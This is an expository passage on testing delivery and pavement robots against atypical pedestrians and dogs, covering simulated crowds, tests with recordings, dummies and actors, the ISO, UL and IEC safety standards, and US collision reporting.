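### How simulated oddness differs from real oddness

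The easiest way to make simulated people unpredictable is to add random motion, as Pohland and colleagues did for training. Random steps in opposite directions partly cancel out, so a pedestrian drifts less than the size of each step suggests. For a simulated pedestrian with a preferred speed of 1 metre per second and the highest deviation in their training, ρ = 0.5, each quarter-second step adds a random sideways movement, typically 12.5 centimetres. After two seconds, the typical drift is only 35 centimetres, ignoring any correction by ORCA. Someone who turns aside at walking pace to meet a friend across the street moves 2 metres in that time.

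The original SARL policy did significantly worse in the mixed crowd, where some people walked in straight lines and ignored everyone else, than in the crowd with random motion. A test that only adds random motion can therefore make a policy look safer than it is.

Simulated people also tend to be slow. The people in Li and colleagues' crossing flow moved at no more than 1.85 metres per second, so a robot has about as much time to avoid them as it would have to avoid a fast walker, and at least half a second more than it would have with a jogger.

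None of these crowds include animals. Adding a small, fast circle to represent a dog would help test the manoeuvre, but not the detector. Pohland and colleagues assume in simulation that the robot knows the position, velocity and radius of every pedestrian it has observed. In such a simulator, the robot would have exact data even on a dog that its detector would miss on a real pavement.

Pedestrians' reactions to the robot are the hardest part of their behaviour to simulate. Most simulated pedestrians either do their share to avoid a collision or ignore the robot completely. Real people may stop to film it, step in front of it to see what it does, or hesitate and then dodge to the same side as the robot. An engineer can program some of these reactions and use them only in testing. For example, a simulated pedestrian could copy the robot's sideways movements half a second late, so that each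 swerve puts the two on a collision course again. Such tests help find failures and compare methods, but their collision rates don't predict the rate on a real pavement.

### Tests with recordings, dummies and actors

Recordings are the safest way to test detection on real people. A person can drive the robot while its software raises alarms without steering, and engineers can check the alarms afterwards. This quickly gives a realistic false-alarm rate, because ordinary pedestrians are plentiful. Measuring the share of missed cases takes much longer. A detector would have to catch 59 atypical pedestrians in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that it catches at least 95% of them. If 1 pedestrian in 500 is atypical, the robot would need to pass about 29,500 people, which takes about three months at 10,000 a month. Someone would also have to search the recordings for atypical pedestrians the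 software missed.

Recordings can't test the robot's response, because recorded people don't react to the robot. Engineers can instead use soft dummies on low, remote-controlled platforms. They can drive a dummy at the robot from 8 metres away, at the speed of a sprinting child or a dog, and repeat the run identically fifty times. The University of Lincoln's limit of 0.5 seconds between detection and the start of the response could serve as one pass mark.

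A dummy has to produce realistic sensor readings. If a dog-shaped dummy on a platform stands higher than a real dog, it returns more laser readings and the robot detects it too easily. Engineers can check for this by parking the robot, recording a real dog on a lead at several distances, and comparing the number of readings with the number from the dummy.

Actors can stop, hesitate and change direction more naturally than dummies, but it isn't safe for them to run at a robot whose brakes are being tested. One solution is for the actor to move in a separate lane, 3 metres to the side, while the software shifts the actor's measured position into the robot's path. The robot then brakes or swerves as if the actor were in front of it. The swerve must stay clear of the actor's lane, and a supervisor needs a stop button that doesn't depend on the robot's own software. This setup tests the tracker,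 the forecast and the manoeuvre, but it doesn't properly test the detector, because the sensors record the actor from the wrong angle.

Published trials on physical robots are much more limited. Pohland and colleagues tested with people who stood still or stopped, and Li and colleagues provide a video of their robot but no collision counts.

Under current guidelines, a robot must do more than avoid collisions. *Principles and guidelines for evaluating social robot navigation algorithms* (2025), by Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, defines good social navigation by eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, social competency, understanding of other agents, proactivity and responsiveness to context. Legibility means that people can tell what the robot is about to do. The paper also gives guidance on choosing metrics, scenarios, data sets and simulators.

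Comfort and politeness matter particularly for atypical pedestrians. A robot that makes a wide detour around every wheelchair user may never hit one, but wheelchair users could reasonably find the detour insulting. Engineers can't measure that from distances alone, so they should ask wheelchair users who took part in the tests.

### Standards for unknown hazards

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with vehicles that cause danger even though nothing in them has broken. It describes its goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a system's specification or performance. It applies, for example, when a laser works but the software doesn't recognise a dog, whereas a failed laser falls under a separate standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 covers series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, from those with driver assistance to fully automated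 ones, so it can apply to robotaxis but isn't written for pavement robots.

According to its table of contents, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) includes a clause on the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios and another on observing vehicles in use and resolving the problems that appear. The 2022 edition was still current in June 2026, and a new one had reached the working-draft stage by July.

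UL 4600 applies more widely, to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. UL lists uses in mining and farming as well as self-driving cars and light drones. The developer writes a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The developer and an independent assessor both check the safety case against the standard, which sets no pass mark.

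The third edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), still the latest in June 2026, provides lists of hazards to consider. According to the scope text reproduced by GlobalSpec, these lists are incomplete and design teams are expected to add to them. Typical questions, according to UL Standards & Engagement, are what happens if mud covers a sensor or a pedestrian steps into the road unexpectedly. The developer has to explain how each part of the system responds, what timing it assumes, what evidence supports the answer and what risk remains.

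UL 4600 relies partly on safety performance indicators to address hazards that nobody listed. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*, explain that these indicators check whether the assumptions in the safety case hold in the field. Suppose a developer assumes in the safety case that 1 pedestrian in 500 is atypical, so the operator expects about 100 in 50,000 encounters. If a review of the recordings finds 300, the assumption is wrong and the developer has to revise the safety case, even if the robot hasn't hit anyone.

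ISO 13482 is the closest of the three to small robots, but it fits delivery robots poorly. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that serve, assist or carry people at up to 20 kilometres per hour. It works from a list of significant hazards and includes domestic animals where appropriate. It also states that no complete, internationally recognised data on pain and injury limits for impacts then existed, so it gives testers no agreed limit for a harmless bump.

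Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. The 2024 public draft has sections on collisions, navigation and autonomous decisions, and an example of how to test braking distance. But its scope is mainly human safety and no longer mentions domestic animals. It sets no requirements for robots in road traffic and leaves autonomous cargo transporters to another standard.

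The other standard, IEC 63281-2-2, is a draft titled *E-transporters* (IEC, 2025). It covers electric vehicles that deliver goods without a driver on board, on public roads and in places such as shopping centres and airports. It is the standard that best fits a pavement delivery robot. A developer who also wants to address unknown hazards could write a safety case in the style of UL 4600.

### Reporting collisions

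In the United States, robotaxi companies send crash reports to NHTSA under a standing order. The version from June 2025 requires a report within five days if automated driving was in use within 30 seconds of a crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The order applies to motor vehicles, so NHTSA would normally have no record of a delivery robot knocking someone over on a pavement. Any duty to report that depends on state or city rules.

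Crash reports also leave out most of what a tester needs. If a child jumps clear of a robotaxi that never detected them, there is no crash to report. Operators can find such cases only in their own recordings, for example by searching for times when someone came within half a metre of the vehicle without triggering an alarm.
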